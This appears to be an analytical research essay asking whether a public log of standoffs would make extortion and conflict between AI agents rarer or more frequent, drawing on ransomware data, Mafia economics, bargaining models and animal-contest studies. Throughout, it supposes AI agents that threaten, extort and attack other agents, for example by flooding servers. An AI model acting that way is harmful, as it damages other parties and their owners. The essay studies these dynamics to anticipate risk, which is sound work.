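Ransomware attackers are probably a better model for threats between AI agents, because they can reach thousands of victims through a network and mostly want money. They lock a victim's files, or copy its data and threaten to publish it, and then demand a ransom.

Victims of cyber extortion have become much less willing to pay. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports that the payment rate was 78.9% in 2022, 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025, according to Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments. SC Media's *Cyber extortion success rate declining* reports that 23% of victims paid in the third quarter of 2025, according to Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to attacks. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports another record low in the second quarter of 2026, with only 15% paying when attackers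 had stolen data without locking files.

Attacks haven't fallen along with payments. According to Chainalysis, the number of attacks that criminals claimed rose by 50% in 2025. Its figures would imply about a third fewer payments than in the previous year, but the median payment rose by 368% to nearly $60,000 and total revenue hardly changed.

One reason may be that attackers lose very little by publishing stolen files. A threatener that loses little by following through can profit even when most targets refuse, so a payment rate of 15% may be enough to keep threats worthwhile, leaving aside the expense of breaking in. A general reluctance to pay also does little to protect an individual refuser if attackers can't tell in advance who will refuse.

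#### Choosing victims without a log

Attackers already try to guess who will pay. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes a split between gangs that attack mid-sized companies in bulk and others that run expensive, targeted operations against large ones. The bulk attackers generally demand less but get paid more often than average.

In the second quarter of 2026, a group called Silent Ransom targeted prominent law firms, whose files are especially damaging if leaked. Its members posed as IT staff by phone and sometimes walked into the offices. A few very large payments, mainly for stolen data, raised the average payment among Coveware's clients by 176% to about $1.9 million, although the median fell by half to $150,000.

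These attackers use a victim's profession or size as a rough substitute for its history. A log would let them rely on the victim's own past responses instead. But Coveware finds that the number of employees is a weak predictor of who is attacked, and that many attackers take whatever easy way in they find. Such an attacker would consult the log after breaking in, to decide how much to demand.

#### Whether paying ends the matter

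Paying a ransom doesn't reliably protect the victim. When police took down the LockBit ransomware group in February 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised victims it would delete. In June 2026 another group, Icarus, stole records belonging to many customers of a software company called Klue. Someone purportedly paid to have the data deleted, but a separate criminal group turned out to have samples and the victims' names, so the customers still faced extortion.

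Coveware thinks such cases make victims less willing to pay. A target deciding whether to pay would therefore want a log to show whether the extorter kept its word to earlier payers, as well as whether it punished earlier refusers. An extorter known for keeping its word could collect more, so even a record of kept promises might encourage extortion.

These cases show that a payer can face a second demand, but they don't show that paying makes one more likely. Coveware's quarterly figures count payments but don't include how often attackers return to victims who paid compared with those who refused.

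### Why raw counts can mislead

Comparing repeat attacks on firms that paid with those on firms that refused could give the wrong answer. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 firms that have each suffered one attack, half have poor security. The poorly secured firms pay 60% of the time and have a 30% chance of a second attack. The others pay 20% of the time and have a 10% chance. Paying does not change any firm's risk of a second attack. Of the 400 payers, 100 suffer a second attack, or 25%. Of the 600 refusers, 100 do, or about 17%. Payers have the higher rate only because poorly secured firms are more likely both to pay and to be attacked again. To measure the effect of paying, a researcher would need to compare similar firms that differed only in whether they paid.

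The samples of victims may also be unrepresentative. Coveware has data only on victims that hire it, and a firm that quietly pays a small ransom may never do so. Chainalysis counts only the payments it can trace. Criminals may exaggerate how many attacks they have carried out. All of these ransomware figures come from companies that sell security or investigative services. New America's data on hostages comes from press reports, government documents, academic studies and a charity for hostages' families, so it probably misses ransoms that governments paid in secret.

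Most importantly, none of these sources record threats that were never made. Jenkins notes that one can always speculate that kidnappers would have taken many more Americans under a softer policy. A log of AI agents' standoffs would have the same gap. If an agent had no entries, a reader couldn't tell whether its reputation had deterred threats or whether nobody had noticed the agent yet.

### Extorters depend on their own reputations

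The threateners discussed so far have mostly been strangers looking for one payment. A protection racket collects from the same shops month after month, which works only if the shopkeepers believe that it punishes those who refuse. Konrad and Skaperdas (1998), in *Extortion*, model gangs and shops and show that gangs may destroy property even in equilibrium. In their model, gangs that look ahead often, but not always, waste less than short-sighted ones.

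Criminals outside a gang can also exploit its reputation. Smith and Varese, in *The role of information and reputation in the Mafia*, add "fakers", who demand money in the Mafia's name without being members. When shopkeepers readily pay, fakers multiply. Shopkeepers then refuse some demands to find out who is genuine, and the real Mafiosi punish some of them to restore the Mafia's reputation. Once shopkeepers readily pay again, the fakers return. Violence in this model is a sign that the Mafia's control is incomplete, because if every shopkeeper believed the threats, all would pay and the Mafia would have nobody to punish.

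*The Extortion Relationship* (2016) simulates this game on a computer with 1,000 shopkeepers on a grid. Each pays 100 if they think the chance of punishment, which does 1,000,000 in damage, is at least 1 in 10,000. After a punishment, a shopkeeper considers another one certain, but the perceived chance then falls by about 9% per step.

In the first version, shopkeepers learn only from their own punishments. If punishing a shopkeeper costs the Mafia 1,000, as much as it collects from ten payments, it soon runs out of money and everyone refuses to pay. In the second version, shopkeepers also see what happens to their neighbours, so one punishment frightens many of them. If they can see at least three squares away, the Mafia can often fund enough punishments to keep control. When punishment is almost free, seeing further also reduces the number of punishments needed.

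Publicity therefore helps an extorter when it shows that the extorter carries out threats. A two-sided record would give AI agents the same wide view, so a single carried-out threat could bring in payments from targets that had never met the threatener. In the simulation, publicity also helps fakers, who end up with between 1.2 and about 100 times the average wealth of the real Mafiosi because they collect payments in the Mafia's name without paying for any punishments.

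Kidnapping can enforce payment, as arson does for a protection racket. Liu and Eisner (2024), in *Beyond Ransom and Political Concessions?*, studied 140 insurgent groups between 1998 and 2012 and linked changes in their kidnapping to whether they extracted resources from the population and provided public services, which they may need kidnapping to enforce. Shortland, in *A Protection Model of Kidnapping*, examines more than 35,000 kidnappings in Colombia and asks why groups that usually sell protection abducted anyone. If such groups seize people partly to punish non-payers, a record of refusing to pay can attract threats as well as deter them.

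A log that tied every entry to a verified identity would stop fakers, because a target could check whether a particular threatener had ever punished anyone. Shopkeepers in Smith and Varese's model would no longer need to refuse demands just to find out who was bluffing, which would remove one cause of the violence. But a new threatener could no longer rely on someone else's reputation. It would have to build its own record, which it could do only by finding a target that refuses and carrying out the threat.

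## Why might two agents with records fight over something small?

A threatener with a record has a reason to carry out its threat even after the target has refused. Suppose that in the running example M later targets would each give the threatener 10, but will refuse if the log shows that it once backed down. Backing down then loses it 10M and carrying out the threat loses it 15, so it loses less by following through whenever M is at least 2. As before, the target loses less by resisting if conceding would attract N further demands of 10 and N is at least 2.

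When M and N both reach 2, neither side will give way once the threatener has made its demand. The table uses these values and adds what each agent can expect from later standoffs with others.

| How it ends | Threatener now | Threatener later | Threatener in total | Target now | Target later | Target in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | +20 | +20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The target yields | +10 | +20 | +30 | −10 | −20 | −30 |
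| The threatener backs down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The threatener carries out the threat | −15 | +20 | +5 | −25 | 0 | −25 |

The target prefers −25 to −30, so it refuses. The threatener then prefers +5 to 0, so it follows through. Each agent chooses sensibly at each step, but together they destroy 40 over a demand of 10.

The agents could fight over a much smaller demand. Once the target has refused, the size of the demand no longer affects the threatener's choice, because it won't get what it asked for either way. If later demands would be larger than the present one, the target's choice depends mostly on them. Suppose the threatener asks for 1, and a concession would attract three further demands of 10. The target would lose 31 by yielding and 25 by resisting, so it would resist, and the two agents would destroy 40 over a demand of 1.

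A threatener may have reason to follow through even if backing down would make each later target only slightly less likely to pay. Suppose each payment is worth 10 and 30 later targets read the log. If a retreat makes each of them 5 percentage points less likely to pay, the threatener expects to lose 1.5 payments, or 15, which is as much as it would lose by following through.

### Why the sum doesn't yet predict a fight

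The table also shows that the threatener should never have made the demand. It keeps its later income of 20 if it leaves the target alone, but ends up with 5 if it threatens and meets resistance. A threatener that sees in the log that this target refuses will look for another target.

The two sums also depend on opposite assumptions about other agents. The threatener expects later targets to pay an agent known for following through, while the target expects later threateners to avoid an agent known for refusing. If all targets refused, the threatener would have no later payments to protect and would back down. If all threateners pressed on, refusing would keep nobody away and the target would do better to pay. Both sums can hold only in a mixed population, where some targets pay fierce threateners and some threateners avoid stubborn targets. When a fierce threatener meets a stubborn target,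 at least one of their reputations must fail to sway the other agent.

So a fight needs some other cause, and one candidate is uncertainty about the target. A threatener that sees a 70% chance of payment, above its break-even point of 60%, makes the threat, and three in ten such threats end in a fight. A log would reduce this uncertainty but couldn't remove it, because it records what a target did, not how much the target still has at stake. Two targets might have identical entries, but if one's owner plans to retire it next week and the other's owner plans to use it for years, the first should pay and the second should refuse.

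Commitments made in advance can also cause fights. An owner may instruct its agent always to follow through on threats because this works well against most targets. The agent will then do so even against a target known to refuse, because it can't act on what it reads in the log.

The last possibility is that readers of the records treat restraint as weakness, so an agent loses standing by leaving somebody alone. Economists have modeled all three possibilities.

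### Contests of endurance

In the two-sided version of Kreps and Wilson's model, one entrant and one incumbent meet many times, and each suspects the other might enjoy fighting. A "strong" entrant gains by entering even if the incumbent fights. If either side gives way once, it reveals that it isn't strong, and the other gets its way for most or all of the remaining rounds. Two weak players may therefore both pretend to be strong, each hoping the other will give way first.

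Their formulas can be applied to the running example by letting the incumbent be the target and the entrant be the threatener. Suppose the two agents face 100 possible standoffs with each other. Each loses 15 more by holding out for another round than by giving in. If the other side gives in with t rounds left, the winner gains 10 in each of them. An agent is willing to hold out only if

(chance that the other gives in this round) × 10t ≥ 15

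In equilibrium, both agents are indifferent between holding out and giving in, so each gives in with a probability of about 1.5/t per round, where t is the number of rounds left. That probability is 1.5% with 100 rounds left and 15% with ten left. Early on, each agent is almost certain to face another fight but is still willing to continue because the prize for outlasting the other is so large.

If each agent initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the other is strong, the fighting lasts for about 25 rounds on average. It destroys about 1,000, which is as much as the target would have lost by yielding all 100 times. Starting with a chance of one in a million on each side gives almost exactly the same result. (These figures treat the rounds as many and short, as Kreps and Wilson do in order to solve the model.)

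#### Unequal reputations settle quickly

The contest changes if one side looks more likely to be strong than the other. Suppose the target has a 1% chance of being strong and the threatener has a 0.1% chance. In the running example, a weak threatener then makes no demand about 90% of the time. If the threatener makes a demand, the target raises its estimate that the threatener is strong to 1%, and the contest continues on equal terms.

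A log would prevent many fights by showing that one agent has the more convincing history. It would do the least good when both agents have long histories of never giving way, because they look equally strong and each would lose a valuable reputation by backing down.

#### Both sides need a future

Kreps and Wilson stress that this kind of contest requires both sides to face uncertainty and have a reputation worth maintaining. In their comparison case, a series of identical entrants each play only once. A weak first entrant then nearly always stays out because it has no later use for a reputation, and the incumbent may fight the first few who enter to deter weak entrants.

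This matters for the choice between one-sided and two-sided records. Without a record, an extortionist that moves from victim to victim is like the entrant that plays once, because its next victim doesn't know what happened with the last one. A two-sided record gives the extortionist a reputation to maintain with every victim.

However, Kreps and Wilson's long contest is between the same two players. They mention populations of entrants and incumbents that meet at random, which is closer to how agents would use a shared log, but they do not analyze this case.

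### Obstinate demands

The players in that model can only fight or give in. In *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000), players also choose how much to ask for. Two agents must agree on how to divide something, and both lose from delay. Each has some chance of being an obstinate type, which always demands a fixed share and rejects anything less. An ordinary agent can imitate an obstinate one.

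If the agents can make offers frequently, an agent that departs from its opening demand reveals that it is ordinary. Abreu and Gul prove that if its opponent may still be obstinate, the agent then has to accept the opponent's demand almost immediately. Each agent therefore waits, hoping that the other will concede first.

Suppose two equally patient agents are dividing 100. Each demands 60, each has a 1% chance of being obstinate, and a month's delay reduces the value of any settlement by 5%. An agent that concedes now gets 40. If it waits a month, it loses about 2 but gains 20 if the other concedes first. It is therefore indifferent between conceding and waiting when the other has about a 10% chance of conceding each month, and in equilibrium both concede at that rate. The standoff can last up to 46 months, by which time any ordinary agent will have conceded.

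On average, an ordinary agent gets 40, the same as it would get by conceding on the first day, so the two agents together waste at least 20 of the 100. If each demanded 80, they would waste at least 60. Almost all of this loss comes from delay, since they fail to agree only if both are truly obstinate, which happens once in 10,000 cases.

The closest equivalent in extortion is a siege, such as when a threatener floods a target's servers, at some expense to itself, until the target pays.

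#### Why greed can backfire

An agent is in a stronger position if it is more likely to be obstinate, if its opponent is less patient, or if it demands less. Demanding less helps because it leaves more for the opponent, which then has more to lose by waiting. To keep the opponent willing to wait, the agent has to concede at a faster rate, so its failure to concede becomes convincing evidence of obstinacy sooner.

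Suppose one agent demands 60, the other demands 70, and each has a 1% chance of being obstinate. The agent demanding 70 concedes immediately 68% of the time. If each agent's chance of being obstinate is one in a million, that rises to 97%.

Abreu and Gul show that the waste disappears as the chance of obstinacy approaches zero, if agents can choose from a wide enough range of demands. Each agent's share is then inversely proportional to its impatience, so two equally patient agents would each take about half. This counts against the pessimistic prediction, because agents believed by everyone to be almost certainly flexible would rarely get stuck.

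But a log would make this condition less likely to hold. After 20 entries in which an agent never moved from its opening demand, other agents would no longer put the chance that it is obstinate at one in a million. Owners can also make an agent truly obstinate by instructing it to accept nothing less than a fixed amount. If 30% of agents had such instructions and their demands were incompatible, 9% of pairs would never settle.

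Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the model in the lab by adding obstinate players to the game. Subjects imitated these players, and the results were qualitatively consistent with the theory. This supports the idea that people will pretend to be stubborn when some of those around them really are, but it is weaker support for any particular estimate of how long they will hold out.

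### Fighting for an audience

In both of these models, the fight is over what one opponent will do next. *Better feared than loved* (Long, 2015) considers two rivals that fight because of what third parties will think. Its examples include Roman generals competing for the support of senators and gangs competing for territory. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent might be two extortionists that collect from the same targets, where each target pays whichever extortionist it fears more.

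Two rivals split a surplus in each of two periods. Each rival is either tough or weak, but observers can't see which, so the split depends on how tough observers believe each rival to be. In Long's example of a sharing rule, a rival's share is its estimated probability of being tough divided by the sum of the two estimates. If observers give one rival a 60% chance of being tough and the other 30%, the first gets two-thirds.

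At the start of each period, both rivals decide whether to attack. If either does, the fight destroys that period's whole surplus and produces a winner. Two equally tough rivals each win half the time, and a tough one beats a weak one more often than not. Observers can't see who started the fight, but they learn who won and revise their estimates of how tough each rival is. The winner gains from both the improvement in its own reputation and the decline in its rival's.

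Neither rival attacks in the second period, because there is no later period to influence. In the first period, at most one rival attacks, always the one that would have the worse reputation if peace held. An attacker gives up its share of the current surplus, hoping for a larger share of the next, which is worth somewhat less because it comes later. Only a rival that expects well under half of the surplus under peace can gain from this.

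#### Attacking to prove observers wrong

Long first assumes that the rivals know no more about their own toughness than the observers do. The rival with the weaker reputation then attacks if

(its share under peace) × (1 + δ) ≤ δ × (its expected share after a fight)

where δ is the value of next period's surplus relative to this period's. Suppose δ is 0.9, the surplus is 100 and a tough rival always beats a weak one. Observers give one rival a 5% chance of being tough and the other a 30% chance. Under peace, the underdog gets 14.3 per period, worth 27.1 in total. If it attacks, it wins 37.5% of the time and its share rises to 85. When it loses, its share falls to 2.5. The average of 33.4 is worth 30.1 today, so it attacks.

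It wouldn't attack if observers gave it a 10% chance instead. Peace would then give it 25 per period, worth 47.5 in total, while a fight would be worth only 33.3. Rivals with equal reputations don't attack each other in this version either, because each already gets half.

Peace depends on the agent with the weaker reputation having something to lose. A log that made that agent look certain to back down could therefore give it a reason to start a fight.

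#### Attacking to avoid losing face

The results change if each rival privately knows how tough it is. A tough rival expects to win more often than observers think, so it is harder to keep peaceful. In the second example, with estimates of 10% and 30%, an underdog that knew it was tough would expect 65.7 from an attack and 47.5 from peace. A weak one would expect only 29.7 from an attack, so it would not attack. Long finds that private knowledge shrinks the range of reputations for which peace is certain. It also shrinks the range for which the underdog always attacks, because weak underdogs are more pessimistic.

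Tough rivals are more inclined to attack, so observers who expect an attack and don't see one conclude that the rival is probably weak.

Suppose observers give one rival, the favourite, a 60% chance of being tough and the other 50%. If nobody expects an attack, the favourite gets 54.5 per period, worth 103.6 in total, and has no reason to fight. But if observers expect a tough favourite to attack 79% of the time, holding back lowers their estimate that it is tough from 60% to 24%, and its share falls to 32.6. Peace is then worth only 61.9, and a tough favourite would expect just as much from attacking. It is therefore willing to attack as often as observers expect, and the overall chance of a fight is 47%.

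Both outcomes are equilibria for the same two rivals with the same reputations, and they differ only in what observers expect. Long proves that when the rivals know their own toughness, an equilibrium with some chance of conflict exists for any pair of starting reputations. The attacker can be the rival with the better reputation, and in this example it attacks more often as its reputation improves. It attacks 34% of the time if observers initially give it a 50% chance of being tough, and 74% of the time if they give it an 80% chance.

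This is the most worrying result for a shared record, because neither a good reputation nor an accurate one prevents the fight. But the model doesn't determine which equilibrium will occur. Agents that inherited human ideas about honour might expect attacks, while agents used to commercial disputes might not.

#### How far the model carries over

Long points out that having only two periods rules out more sophisticated behaviour, such as one rival paying the other to stay peaceful. The payment would have to come from a surplus that exists only after the other has held back, and the first rival would then keep the money. Over a longer period, such payments might work. Long's example is the Danegeld that the Anglo-Saxons paid to the Vikings to prevent attacks. Two agents that met often could perhaps settle this way, although the log would then show that one of them had paid.

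A log would presumably also record who started each fight, which Long's observers can't see. He suggests that hiding this may remove a motive for conflict. If an agent knew that its rival was about to attack and that observers would see who attacked, it might also attack to look tough.

### Violence in a community of strangers

Silverman (2002), in *Street Crime and Street Culture*, studies a population whose members meet at random and can see each other's reputations. This setting is closer to a shared log than repeated meetings between the same two rivals would be. Drawing on the sociologist Elijah Anderson's studies of Philadelphia neighbourhoods, he divides people into three types. "Street" types gain by attacking someone passive, "decent" types always lose by being violent, and "weak" types can't fight. When two people meet, each chooses between violence and passivity without knowing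 the other's type.

The running example fits Silverman's street types. His decent types are never violent. Suppose an attacker gains 10 from a passive victim, who loses 10, while two violent people lose 25 each. Without reputations, street types attack everybody as long as they make up less than 40% of the population, so any two who meet will fight.

Reputations have two opposite effects. One is that agents known to be street types are more careful with each other. In the running example, each chooses violence only 40% of the time when two of them meet, so both are violent in 16% of their meetings instead of every one. This is the benefit that optimists expect from a log.

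However, a street type without a reputation may attack a known street type, even though it expects the other to fight back, because it wants the same reputation. Silverman shows that this can be an equilibrium if the discounted future gain from being known as a street type is at least as large as the extra loss from a fight. In the running example, the reputation has to be worth at least 15, the gain from one and a half successful attacks.

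Decent types can make the same calculation. They gain nothing from attacking anybody, but a street reputation protects them from being attacked. Silverman finds that a small minority of street types can therefore draw a much larger part of the population into violence. In the published version, Silverman (2004) concludes that street reputations have social benefits, but the harm outweighs them when people who gain nothing directly from crime join in.

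The community can only learn of a fight if both sides were violent, and even then it doesn't always find out. Attacking someone who is likely to be passive therefore does little for one's reputation, so decent types prefer to attack opponents who look dangerous. A log that recorded only carried-out threats might have a similar effect, since an agent could get into it only by finding an opponent that wouldn't give way.

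Silverman also finds that people have less reason to be violent the longer they have been in the community. New arrivals have the greatest need to establish a reputation, and a population of AI agents might include many of them.

### When records deter and when they escalate

In the running example, all of this affects whether a threatener makes its demand. Suppose that it has M later targets that would each pay 10, that it will follow through if refused, and that readers who see it hold back will cut its later income by a fraction s. By making the threat, it expects 10p − 15(1 − p) + 10M, where p is again its estimate that the target will yield. By holding back, it expects 10M(1 − s). It makes the threat if

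p > 0.6 − 0.4Ms

The table gives the lowest chance of payment at which a threat is worthwhile.

| Later income lost by holding back | 2 later targets | 10 later targets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| 5% | 56% | 40% |
| 10% | 52% | 20% |
| 15% | 48% | 0% |

If readers of the log draw no conclusion when an agent doesn't make a threat, the threatener needs the same 60% chance of payment however many readers there are. A log showing that the target will probably refuse then deters the threat, even though both sides would fight if the threatener made it. If readers take holding back as weakness, a larger audience makes threats more likely. With ten later targets, a threatener that would lose 15% of its income by holding back will threaten an agent even if it knows the agent will refuse.

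Deterrence also requires a difference between the two agents' records. It works best if one has clearly shown more resolve than the other and the one with less can back down without serious harm. The threatener must also be free to change its mind after reading the log. An escalated fight is more likely if neither agent has a record of backing down, if the log doesn't show how much each has at stake, or if owners have fixed their agents' instructions in advance.

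A log of standoffs usually wouldn't show restraint, because a threat that nobody made leaves no entry. Readers could draw conclusions from a missing entry only if they knew the agent had a reason to make a threat, such as a rival having just taken over its customers. Losing face should therefore matter less between strangers than between agents whose quarrel is already public.

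## If bystanders can see who won, do fights become rarer?

Animals often fight in view of others that may later face one of them. Biologists call a bystander an eavesdropper if it uses what it saw to decide how to treat the fighters. In contest models, an eavesdropper gives way to an opponent that won its last encounter and fights one that lost. An AI agent could follow the same rule by checking only its opponent's latest entry in a shared log.

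Johnstone's *Eavesdropping and animal conflict* (2001) added eavesdroppers to a standard model of animal conflict and found that fights became more common. According to Scientific American's *Eavesdropping Increases Violence Among Animals*, many researchers had expected eavesdropping to make groups less violent, because it would help animals avoid dangerous opponents.

### The Hawk–Dove game with eavesdroppers

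In the Hawk–Dove game, two animals compete for a prize worth v, and each either fights (plays hawk) or gives way (plays dove). If both fight, each has an even chance of winning the prize, and the loser suffers a loss of c. If only one fights, it takes the prize, and if neither does, each has an even chance of getting it. Nobody is hurt in either case.

Suppose the prize is worth 10 and the loser of a fight loses 20. The table shows what an animal earns on average.

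| | Opponent fights | Opponent gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Animal fights | −5 | 10 |
| Animal gives way | 0 | 5 |

If a share h of the population always fights and the rest always give way, a hawk earns 10 − 15h and a dove earns 5 − 5h. These are equal when h is one half. If hawks were more common than that, doves would do better and leave more offspring, so the population settles at half hawks. Whenever c is greater than v, the stable share of hawks is v/c. Here, two hawks meet in 25% of encounters, and the average animal earns 2.5, or 0.25v.

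*Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict* (Baker, Dall and Rankin, 2012) restates Johnstone's model with explicit formulas. Each animal plays many rounds and never meets the same opponent twice. In every encounter, the animal that gets the prize counts as the winner, even if there was no fight. An animal that gives way to a hawk therefore counts as a loser, just like one that fought and lost.

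The population settles where hawks, doves and eavesdroppers all earn the same.

| Strategy | Share of the population | Share when v/c = 0.5 | Chance that it won its last encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawks | v/c | 50% | 68.75% |
| Eavesdroppers | 8v(c − v)/(c² + 8cv) | 40% | 37.5% |
| Doves | The rest | 10% | 6.25% |

The last column comes from the probability p that a hawk wins an encounter. A hawk beats other hawks half the time and doves every time. It beats an eavesdropper every time if it won its last encounter, and half the time if it lost. So p = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × (1 + p)/2, which gives p = 0.6875.

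Fights now happen in 43.75% of encounters, up from 25% without eavesdroppers. Two hawks still meet in 25% of encounters, and they always fight. A hawk meets an eavesdropper in 40% of encounters, and they fight if the hawk lost its last encounter, which adds 12.5 percentage points. Two eavesdroppers meet in 16% of encounters, and they fight if both lost their last encounter, which adds 6.25 points.

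Each encounter has one prize worth 10, and each fight destroys 20. Two animals share an average of 10 − 20 × 0.25 = 5 without eavesdroppers and 10 − 20 × 0.4375 = 1.25 with them, where 0.25 and 0.4375 are the probabilities of a fight. The average payoff per animal falls from 2.5 to 0.625, or from 0.25v to 0.0625v.

### Why winning becomes worth more than the prize

Johnstone's explanation is that a visible win makes the next opponent less likely to fight, which effectively adds to the value of the prize. In the example, a hawk that won its last encounter takes 10 from any eavesdropper it meets. If it had lost, the eavesdropper would fight back and the hawk would earn −5 on average. Since 40% of opponents are eavesdroppers, the earlier win is worth 0.4 × 15 = 6 in the next encounter alone. It also makes the hawk more likely to win that encounter, which gives it the same advantage in the one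 after, and so on. In total, a win is worth 7.5 to a hawk on top of the prize of 10.

The share of hawks is still v/c, but eavesdroppers have replaced most of the doves. Half of all animals lost their last encounter, so eavesdroppers fight half the time. This raises the proportion of animals that fight in a given encounter from 50% to 70%.

Eavesdroppers avoid some fights by giving way to many of the hawks. If 70% of animals chose to fight without knowing anything about their opponents, 49% of encounters would end in a fight, but the actual figure is 43.75%. Eavesdropping therefore does steer animals away from dangerous opponents, as some researchers expected, but it also increases aggression, and that effect is larger.

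Doves do badly because 15 out of 16 lost their last encounter, which leads almost every eavesdropper that meets one to attack it. Targets known for paying ransoms could be in a similar position.

The formulas give the following results for other values of v/c.

| Prize as a share of the loser's loss (v/c) | Encounters that end in a fight, without eavesdroppers | With eavesdroppers | Average payoff, without eavesdroppers | With eavesdroppers |
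|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 3.75% | 0.45v | 0.31v |
| 0.25 | 6.25% | 16.7% | 0.375v | 0.167v |
| 0.5 | 25% | 43.75% | 0.25v | 0.0625v |
| 0.75 | 56.25% | 72% | 0.125v | 0.02v |

When a fight is very damaging compared with the prize, fights are rare with or without eavesdropping, but eavesdropping makes them almost four times as common. It also lowers the average payoff by a factor of (1 + 2v/c)², where v is the value of the prize and c is the damage from a fight, so the proportional loss is greatest when the prize is nearly worth fighting for.

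Eavesdroppers never make up more than half of the population, and they reach half when the loser's loss is four times the prize. They do best when they are rare, because their own behaviour is hard to predict. An eavesdropper's last result is a good guide to how others will treat it but a weaker guide to what it will do next, which depends on its next opponent's last result.

### Unreliable records and related opponents

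Baker and colleagues also consider eavesdroppers that sometimes mistake a win for a loss or vice versa. As errors become more frequent, fighting falls back towards its level without eavesdropping, because a win offers less protection if the next opponent may believe it was a loss. But it takes a lot of errors to make much difference. In the example, about 41% of encounters still end in a fight if eavesdroppers are wrong about one result in ten, and 35% do if they are wrong about one in four. The figure returns to 25% only when the record carries no information about who won.

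Errors can make eavesdropping more common when the prize is large compared with the loss from fighting. Two eavesdroppers that both lost their last encounters would normally fight, but a mistake by either one prevents the fight.

The other complication is relatedness, which Baker and colleagues define as how much more likely than chance an animal is to meet opponents with the same inherited strategy, for example because relatives live close together. Without eavesdropping, doves take over once relatedness reaches v/(v + c), or one third in the example. With eavesdropping, doves also take over if relatedness is high enough, and the fighting stops. At moderate relatedness, aggressive animals meet each other more often, so there are more fights than you would expect from the overall level of aggression.

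Baker and colleagues found that eavesdropping reduced fighting only when the prize was worth nearly as much as the loss from fighting, the record was almost random, and relatedness was moderate. When they let each inherited strategy produce a mixture of hawks, doves and eavesdroppers, this exception disappeared. Among AI agents, the nearest equivalent to relatedness might be a firm's agents dealing mostly with other agents that have the same instructions.

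### When the record shows who is stronger

In Johnstone's model, all animals are equally strong and luck decides who wins a fight, so a win doesn't help predict who would win the next one. *Social Eavesdropping* (Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt, 2007) instead assumes that strength varies and that the stronger animal always wins. Each animal knows its own strength but not its opponent's. Both fighters suffer losses, which are usually larger when they are evenly matched because it takes longer to find out which is stronger.

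To simplify, suppose that each fighter loses 10 however well matched they are. The prize is still 10, and two animals that both give way get 5 each. The average payoffs are then the same as in the first table, but fewer animals fight. Suppose the strongest share x of the population fights. The weakest animal in this group would lose to every other member, so it gains only when its opponent gives way. Fighting earns it 10(1 − x) − 10x on average, and giving way earns it 5(1 − x). These are equal when x is one third, so a third of the animals fight. In the ordinary Hawk–Dove game, half would fight, because a weak animal would still have an even chance of winning.

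Suppose three members of this strongest third meet. Two of them fight while the other watches, and then the watcher fights the loser. If the animals drew no conclusions from these fights, each pair would fight once, making three fights. However, Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt show that if the watcher loses, it should never challenge the winner of the first fight. If the watcher wins, it and the first winner have both beaten the same animal. In this example, either should then challenge the other only if it is in the strongest fifth of the group, or the strongest 1 in 15 of the whole population. The average number of fights falls from 3 to about 2.1.

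Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt prove that eavesdropping, or watching others fight, reduces aggression whenever strength varies. Weak animals have little reason to fight for a reputation, because they would probably lose and gain none. An animal they have seen win is also dangerous to them, so giving way saves them from a loss. If all animals are equally strong, seeing one win doesn't affect how willing the others are to fight.

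McElreath (2003), in *Reputation and the evolution of conflict*, also concluded that reputation tends to reduce fighting, according to Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt.

The 2007 model assumes that the stronger animal always wins and that groups have only three members. Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt expect that eavesdropping would reduce aggression by less if the weaker animal sometimes won, although they couldn't solve that version. They leave open whether larger networks would behave differently.

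#### Learning from one's own fights

Opponents can also learn who is stronger from their own fights, without a public record. *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game* (Hall, Porter and Dawkins, 2019) simulates two animals of unequral strength that meet repeatedly. The animals start out unsure of their chances of winning and update their estimates with Bayes' rule after each fight. An animal that starts out considering every chance of winning equally likely, then loses three fights in a row, should estimate its chance of winning the next at 1/5.

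The most successful strategies in the simulations began with a short period of assessment, then settled into a stable relationship without fights. A public record could spare two agents meeting for the first time some of the fights in that early period, if each had already fought others. It would add little for two agents that deal with each other every day.

#### What a log would reveal about AI agents

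Whether a public record reduces fighting seems to depend on whether it mainly reveals strength or resolve. A weak agent can't earn a record of strength by choosing to fight, because it will lose, but any agent that accepts the losses can earn a record of resolve. In Johnstone's model, where all animals are equally strong, a visible win is some evidence of resolve, since 69% of animals that won their last encounter are hawks.

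An AI agent's budget or computing power already gives outsiders some idea of its strength, so a log would mostly add information about resolve. That makes the situation closer to Johnstone's case. But outsiders may know much less about other kinds of strength, such as how well an agent's servers can withstand an attack. A record of past attacks could then prevent some new attacks that would have failed.

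### How animals treat fighters they have watched

The Japan Times' *Fight club* (2001) describes experiments, known to Johnstone, in which Peter McGregor of the University of Copenhagen let Siamese fighting fish watch a fight and then introduced them to one of the fighters. The watchers took four times as long to approach the winner as the loser. Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt cite a 1998 experiment by Oliveira and colleagues in which males of the same species were most willing to fight males they had seen lose, less willing to fight males they had never seen, and least willing to fight males they had seen win.

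Earley and Dugatkin (2002), in *Eavesdropping on visual cues in green swordtail (Xiphophorus helleri) fights*, found similar behaviour in another small fish. Bystanders that had seen a fish win were less likely to start, escalate or win a contest with it. Watching a fight doesn't seem to make swordtails more timid in general, because it had no effect on how they treated fish that weren't involved.

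The bystander fish also avoided losers that had escalated the fight before losing, whereas Johnstone's eavesdroppers would attack any loser. This difference matters for a confrontation log. In the running example, a target that refuses to pay and suffers a loss of 25 has lost the fight, but it has shown that threatening it leads to losses for the attacker.

If readers of a log give credit for resisting as well as for winning, that credit could protect weak agents that are willing to fight. But it would also give them a reason to enter fights they are bound to lose. Fighting becomes rarer in the 2007 model, but that result depends on weak animals having nothing to gain from such fights.

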